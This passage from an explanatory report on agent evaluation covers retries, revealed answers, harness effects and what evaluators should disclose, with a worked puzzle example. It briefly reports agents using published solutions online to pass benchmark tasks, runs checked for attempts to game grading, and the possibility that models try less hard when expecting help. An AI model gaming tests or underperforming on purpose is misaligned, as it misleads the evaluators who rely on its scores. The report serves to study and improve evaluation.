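The figure of 169 is easy to check. At 97.5% confidence, forty failures are compatible with a success rate of at most 8.8% at all four milestones together, so the product is at most about one in 16,600. An unbroken run of four successes can start at any of B − 3 points. When B is 169, that gives 166 chances of one in 16,600, which add up to 1%. The product is smaller than one in 2,700 because the rule uses no prior and limits how often an evaluator who follows it would be wrong about any given model.

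These guarantees assume that the success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's success rate at that milestone in real use, whatever has happened before. This can't be checked from the test runs. Learning from earlier attempts would violate the assumption, and so would a hidden cause that affects several milestones. Suppose every attempt in a campaign succeeds if an online service is working and fails if it isn't, and the service works in one campaign out of ten. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 10% success rate. Multiplying them gives an estimate of 1%, but the agent would finish 10% of campaigns.

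Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better methods from other fields that study rare events. That work has begun, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as "still in its infancy".

### Upper bound, lower bound or neither

If a harness reveals an answer only after K failures, the assisted completion rate is an upper bound on the rate when runs end at the Kth failure instead, because a run that would have finished alone never triggers a reveal. This assumes that the model doesn't try less hard because it expects help. The bound is often useless, as with the five boxes, where it is 100% for any model. It is more useful when a model can fail even with help. In *VisEscape*, GPT-4o-mini escaped from 46.7% of the rooms with hints, so if the hints did no harm, its rate without them can't be very high.

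Oracle carryover offers no such guarantee, because it changes the record even for models that were doing well.

A milestone estimate can be an upper bound if every route to the goal passes through the milestones in order, the prepared states are at least as good as any the agent would reach, and no hidden cause links the milestones. The evaluator also has to use the upper limit of the estimate, not its average. The estimate is more likely to be a lower bound when the starting states come from the agent's own successful runs, as in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, and the agent might also find other routes. If an expert prepares tidy states for an open-ended task, the estimate is neither bound, because the tidy states tend to make it too high and the missed routes tend to make it too low.

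Evaluators can find out which error is larger on similar tasks that the model sometimes finishes alone. Peng and colleagues propose taking the logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the observed one. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the predicted rate for all four is 41%. If it actually succeeds 10% of the time, the result is +1.41, so the prediction was too high. In the scavenger hunt, the milestone estimate was 39.2% and the agent finished 79% of runs, so the result is −0.70 and the prediction was too low. The same sign on many similar tasks is a reason to expect an error in that direction on the task the model never finishes, but it isn't proof, because that task is probably harder and has no observed success rate to check against.

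Failure with help is usually better evidence of what a model would do alone than success with help. A model that keeps failing a milestone from a correct start is unlikely to get past it alone, unless there is another route. Success from a correct start is weaker evidence because the model may never get that far by itself, although an attacker might do the early steps for it.

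## What should evaluators disclose about retries and revealed answers?

Evidence from assisted runs is useful only if readers know how much help the model got. They need to know how many steps the model solved, and on which try, to separate its work from the harness's. Comparing two scores requires the rules for both, because a model with five tries per step has an advantage over one with two. Repeating the test requires the exact messages and settings.

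### A score belongs to a model and a harness

Several papers from 2026 argue that a score describes a model together with its agent harness. Their experiments didn't vary the rules for revealing answers, but the results indicate how much an undisclosed setting can matter.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three agent harnesses on 100 software bugs, twice each. The minimal harness did nothing about failed tool calls. The improved one shortened the record and retried failed calls. The full one also had the model check its work and returned to an earlier state when something went wrong.

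| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5, and each model came first in one harness. But the researchers deliberately picked models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, so small differences between models were likely. They count six reversals between pairs of models, and three of those depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

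Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged to see whether changing the harness matters more than rerunning the same test. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness and rerunning the test each changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Some combinations of model and harness did stand out. On a larger set of tasks, one model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. In those runs, responses often hit a length limit, and OpenCode didn't let the model continue.

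In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues found a reversal much harder to attribute to chance. On 45 software tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 36.1% to 30.6% in the Codex CLI harness but lost 32.2% to 62.8% in OpenCode.

Other studies found that the model mattered far more than the harness. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the average effect of each harness was under one point, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that changing the harness roughly preserves rankings but not scores. These results are compatible with the reversals, because a harness effect of a few points can reorder only models whose scores are close.

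Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain why testing on more tasks doesn't solve this problem. They define the reliability of a ranking as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between whatever is being ranked. For models, it is

M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h)),

where *t* is the number of tasks and *h* the number of harnesses. M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T comes from models doing better on particular tasks, H from models doing better in particular harnesses, and E is everything else. More tasks shrink T/t and E/(t × h) but leave H/h unchanged. If M and H are equal, a test with one harness can never exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has.

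On nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model-harness combinations but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Likewise, if a reveal rule helps some models more than others, even a thousand puzzles under that rule can't establish which model would lead under another.

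*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a harness intervention. Agents had to find and operate a specialist scientific model, for example to estimate galaxies' redshifts from images. The researchers varied how much the instructions explained, from nothing extra to a full recipe, along with the size of the model, the time limit and two other settings. They ran every one of the 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks.

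On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own model, information had the largest effect. It changed the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical variation between repeated runs, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for model size. With Claude Sonnet 5, however, the time limit mattered more than information. All runs in a group received the same information from the start, so the experiment did not test the effect of help given after a failure.

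In another experiment, Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a tool that scored their current answer against the reference solution whenever they called it. The tool raised scores on every task for both models tested. Readers who didn't know about it would credit the whole gain to the models.

Hints and revealed answers can affect results much more than the harness changes in most of these studies. In *VisEscape*, for example, hints raised GPT-4o's success rate from 13.3% to 95%. Evaluators therefore have at least as much reason to disclose hints and revealed answers as to name the agent harness.

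### What existing standards cover

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a Harness Card, a form to accompany every published agent score. It has fields for the maximum number of steps, the stopping rule, the retry policy, points where a human must approve an action, and whether outsiders can check failures after the run. It has no field for hints, revealed answers or the credit they earn. The retry field is also ambiguous, because the completed example uses it to describe repeating a tool call after a fault such as a timeout, not another graded try at a step.

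*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that leaderboards list combinations of model and harness instead of models alone, along with the tokens used per solved task and the types of failure. A list in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes what counts as an attempt, the budget, and whether the agent knew the budget. Of the 102 evaluations the paper covers, 90 did not state whether the agent knew.

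The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), covers whether tasks test the intended skill, whether grading is sound, and how evaluators report results. Applying it to ten popular benchmarks revealed problems that could distort performance estimates by up to 100% in relative terms. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) is a good example of how to use the checklist. The paper goes through the three parts, describes how a separate agent inspects each run for attempts to game the grading, and names the lack of a human baseline as the benchmark's main gap.

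Government guidance is at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments until March 2026 on a draft that covers both language models and agents (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, and one of its three stages covers analysing and reporting results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations from its *Best Practice Document* and refers readers to NIST and others, but says many of its practices also apply to agents.

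An evaluator could fill in the whole Harness Card and still not mention that the harness had given the model half the answers. The simplest remedy is to add a section on interventions to forms like this.

### A minimum disclosure

| What to disclose | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The trigger for help and the attempt limit, K | How many chances the model had before help arrived |
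| The exact wording of verdicts, hints and reveals | How much each message gave away |
| What the model knew about the rule in advance | Whether it had a reason to wait for help |
| The credit rule and the denominator | Whether revealed steps raised the score |
| The budget used by failed tries | Whether a run ended for lack of skill or lack of budget |
| The number of interventions for each model | Which model got the most help |
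| The rule for human players | Whether the comparison with people is fair |
| Transcripts | Whether the harness followed its own rules |

The number of tries can change which model ranks first. In *When Agents Fail*, each agent attempted every task four times, independently and without feedback. With Codex CLI, MiniMax M3 solved 55.6% of the 45 software tasks at least once, compared with 46.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but DeepSeek had the higher average solve rate over the four runs, 36.1% to 30.6%. Either model could rank first in a report that gave only the percentage "solved" without explaining how the four attempts were counted.

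The exact wording matters because the gain from a retry depends on the feedback, as the *Seq@K* experiments showed. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) tested 14 models that turn questions into database queries. If a query was wrong, a researcher could suggest up to two corrections. The paper reports first-try accuracy alongside accuracy within three tries, with intervals, and recommends stating how many tries each model needed.

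On nine questions about mathematical software, Gemma 3 answered three correctly on the first try and eight within three tries. DeepSeek's reasoning model answered seven correctly on the first try and still had only seven after corrections. Nine questions are too few to establish which model is better, but reporting only one of the two scores would have hidden how much more Gemma 3 gained from corrections.

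Evaluators should also disclose the corrections they give the model between tries. In one sample exchange, the researcher told the model that a relationship in its query pointed the wrong way. That hint makes the accuracy within three tries an assisted score, not the model's own within-K accuracy. The same label would also apply to a very different test in which the researcher replied only "wrong".

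Detailed written rules can still leave room for unequal help. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 rules for the testers who carried out a model's instructions in a hacking test. Most steps allowed five tries, and an early scan allowed ten. After the last failure, the tester gave the model the correct command and its outcome. If the model misunderstood that message, the tester could explain it without using up a try.

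Some of these rules are hard to reconcile. One rules out hints, but another lets the tester choose a command that will work when the model suggests several. The main text sets a limit of five attempts per step, but the appendix multiplies that limit by the number of substeps. Testers could also ask the model to clarify vague advice. The researchers suspect that this favoured Llama 3.1, which gave more general advice than GPT-4o and so prompted more requests. Publishing the rules lets readers see such problems, but they would also need a count of the requests for each model to judge how much the requests mattered.

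The evaluator should quote any instructions about help and state whether earlier revealed answers stayed visible to the model, since either can lead it to expect a reveal.

The credit rule and the denominator both need stating, since either one can turn the five-box score of 57.8% into 100%.

Failed tries can use up much of the budget. In the five-box puzzle, the model with a 25% chance per try makes an average of 8.7 failed tries per run, while the model with a 50% chance makes 4.4. If a run allowed only ten entries, the weaker model would often run out before the last box, and its score would make it look bad at late boxes. An average can also hide a few failures that used far more tokens than other runs. For one combination in *When Agents Fail*, the 5% of software runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs reached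 a limit as well as the average budget used.

Intervention counts are most useful when broken down by step, because an average of two reveals per run could mean that a model has trouble throughout or that it always fails the same two steps. Human players used for comparison should follow the same intervention rule as the models, or the report should explain how their rule differed. Qian and colleagues did not explain this for the human players of EscapeBench.

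Transcripts are necessary because a harness's own record can be wrong. In *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, a simulated user releases information during the run. The log flags information that the simulator recorded as released but left out of its message, and graders then treat that information as withheld. A harness that counts revealed answers could similarly count one that the model never received if a message was cut short.

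*CheckerBench* (2026) is a good example of how to record human help. While the benchmark was being built, a reviewer could diagnose a failed attempt and revise the prompt, up to a total of three attempts. A ledger links each attempt to the prompt version, the changes, the reviewer's diagnosis, the full trace, the verdict and how the attempt ended. These attempts are separate from the runs used for the main results. Evaluators could log hints and revealed answers in the same way.

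### Two results statements for the box puzzle

Evaluators should report any assisted score alongside first-attempt accuracy, accuracy within K attempts and unassisted completion. If resources allow, they should also include a set of runs without reveals, in which the model has no reason to expect help.

Suppose an evaluator tests the weaker model on 200 puzzles. This statement would be inadequate:

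> The model completed 100% of the puzzles, with assistance where necessary.

It may well be true, but the model could have opened all 1,000 boxes by itself or none of them. An adequate statement, with invented results close to those calculated earlier, might read:

> The model (version 2.1, harness version 1.4) attempted 200 different five-box puzzles once each, with three graded tries per box. The harness replied "Wrong code." after each wrong try. After the third, it added "The code for box [number] is [code]," and the model could enter that code. The instructions announced this rule, and all earlier tries stayed in the model's context. The model opened 250 of the 1,000 boxes on the first try (25.0%, 95% interval 22.3% to 27.7%) and 578 within three tries (57.8%, 54.7% to 60.9%). Revealed boxes earned no credit but stayed in the denominator. The model finished all 200 puzzles, 13 of them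 without a reveal (6.5%, 3.8% to 10.8%). The harness revealed 422 codes, or 2.1 per puzzle. Of 2,312 graded tries, 1,734 failed. No run reached the limit of 50 turns. In separate runs on the same puzzles, the instructions offered no help and each run ended at the first failed box. The model opened 262 boxes (26.2%) and finished 14 puzzles (7.0%) in these runs. It opened box 1 in 118 of them, compared with 116 of the runs with reveals. No people attempted the puzzles. The evaluator has published transcripts for 20 puzzles, and counts of tries and reveals by box for all 200.

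Comparing the two groups at box 1, before any code has been revealed, tests whether the promise of help made the model try less hard. The nearly equal results are reassuring, but with 200 runs in each group, the difference has a margin of error of about ten points, so a small loss of effort could go unnoticed.

Readers can also use the statement to find other scores. Someone who prefers half credit for revealed boxes can add 211 to the 578 and get 78.9%. Someone who doubts the 57.8% because some boxes came after a reveal can use the 26.2% from the separate runs.

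### Cost, clutter and leaked answers

Most of this disclosure takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator can calculate first-attempt accuracy, within-K accuracy and unassisted completion from the same assisted runs. Only the runs without reveals need more calls to the model, and they are shorter. In the puzzle, a run that ends at the first failed box takes an average of 5.1 graded tries, compared with 11.6 for a run with reveals. Adding one run without reveals per puzzle therefore increases the number of tries by 44%.

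An evaluator who can't afford that could use a subset of the tasks, but a small subset will detect only large effects. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a dozen-point difference only about half the time. Repeated runs also add to the cost. Wiedmann and colleagues found that 42% of their configurations finished in some runs but not in others, and they recommend about five runs of each.

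Evaluators could free up some of the money by running fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that nine agent benchmarks, which together cost more than $47,000 to run, could rank models about as reliably for $19,000 if evaluators spread the tasks more evenly. If an evaluation already has hundreds of similar tasks, testing some of them under a second rule is likely to be more informative than adding another hundred under the first.

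These details could clutter a leaderboard, where each model gets one line. The scores and the number of reveals can go in the main table, and the wording, settings and counts by step can go in an appendix or a data file. The example Harness Card has seven rows, and even the 25 rules of Isozaki and colleagues fill only a few pages. If there is room for only one number, it should be an unassisted score. An assisted score that appears alone needs a label such as "answers revealed after 3 tries".

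Leaking the answer key is a more serious risk, because agents use published solutions when they can find them. Liu and Han found that agents fetched the official fix from the project's public site in 71% of early DeepSeek and Qwen trials with web access, so they discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access. NIST found that GPT-5 had solved three Cybench tasks, and o3 one, using solutions posted online.

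Any transcript of a successful run contains correct answers, whether or not the harness revealed any. When the harness does reveal answers, the transcript also contains those that models couldn't find, which are the most valuable ones to keep secret. Deleting the harness's message isn't enough to remove a revealed answer, since the model will usually repeat it when entering it and may use it again in later calculations.

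Evaluators can still publish the number of tries and reveals at each step and the wording of each message, with a placeholder for the answer as in the statement above. They can release full transcripts for a few tasks that they then retire from the test, and let outside reviewers inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Readers could then check the rules and the arithmetic themselves, but would have to trust the reviewers about the unpublished runs.
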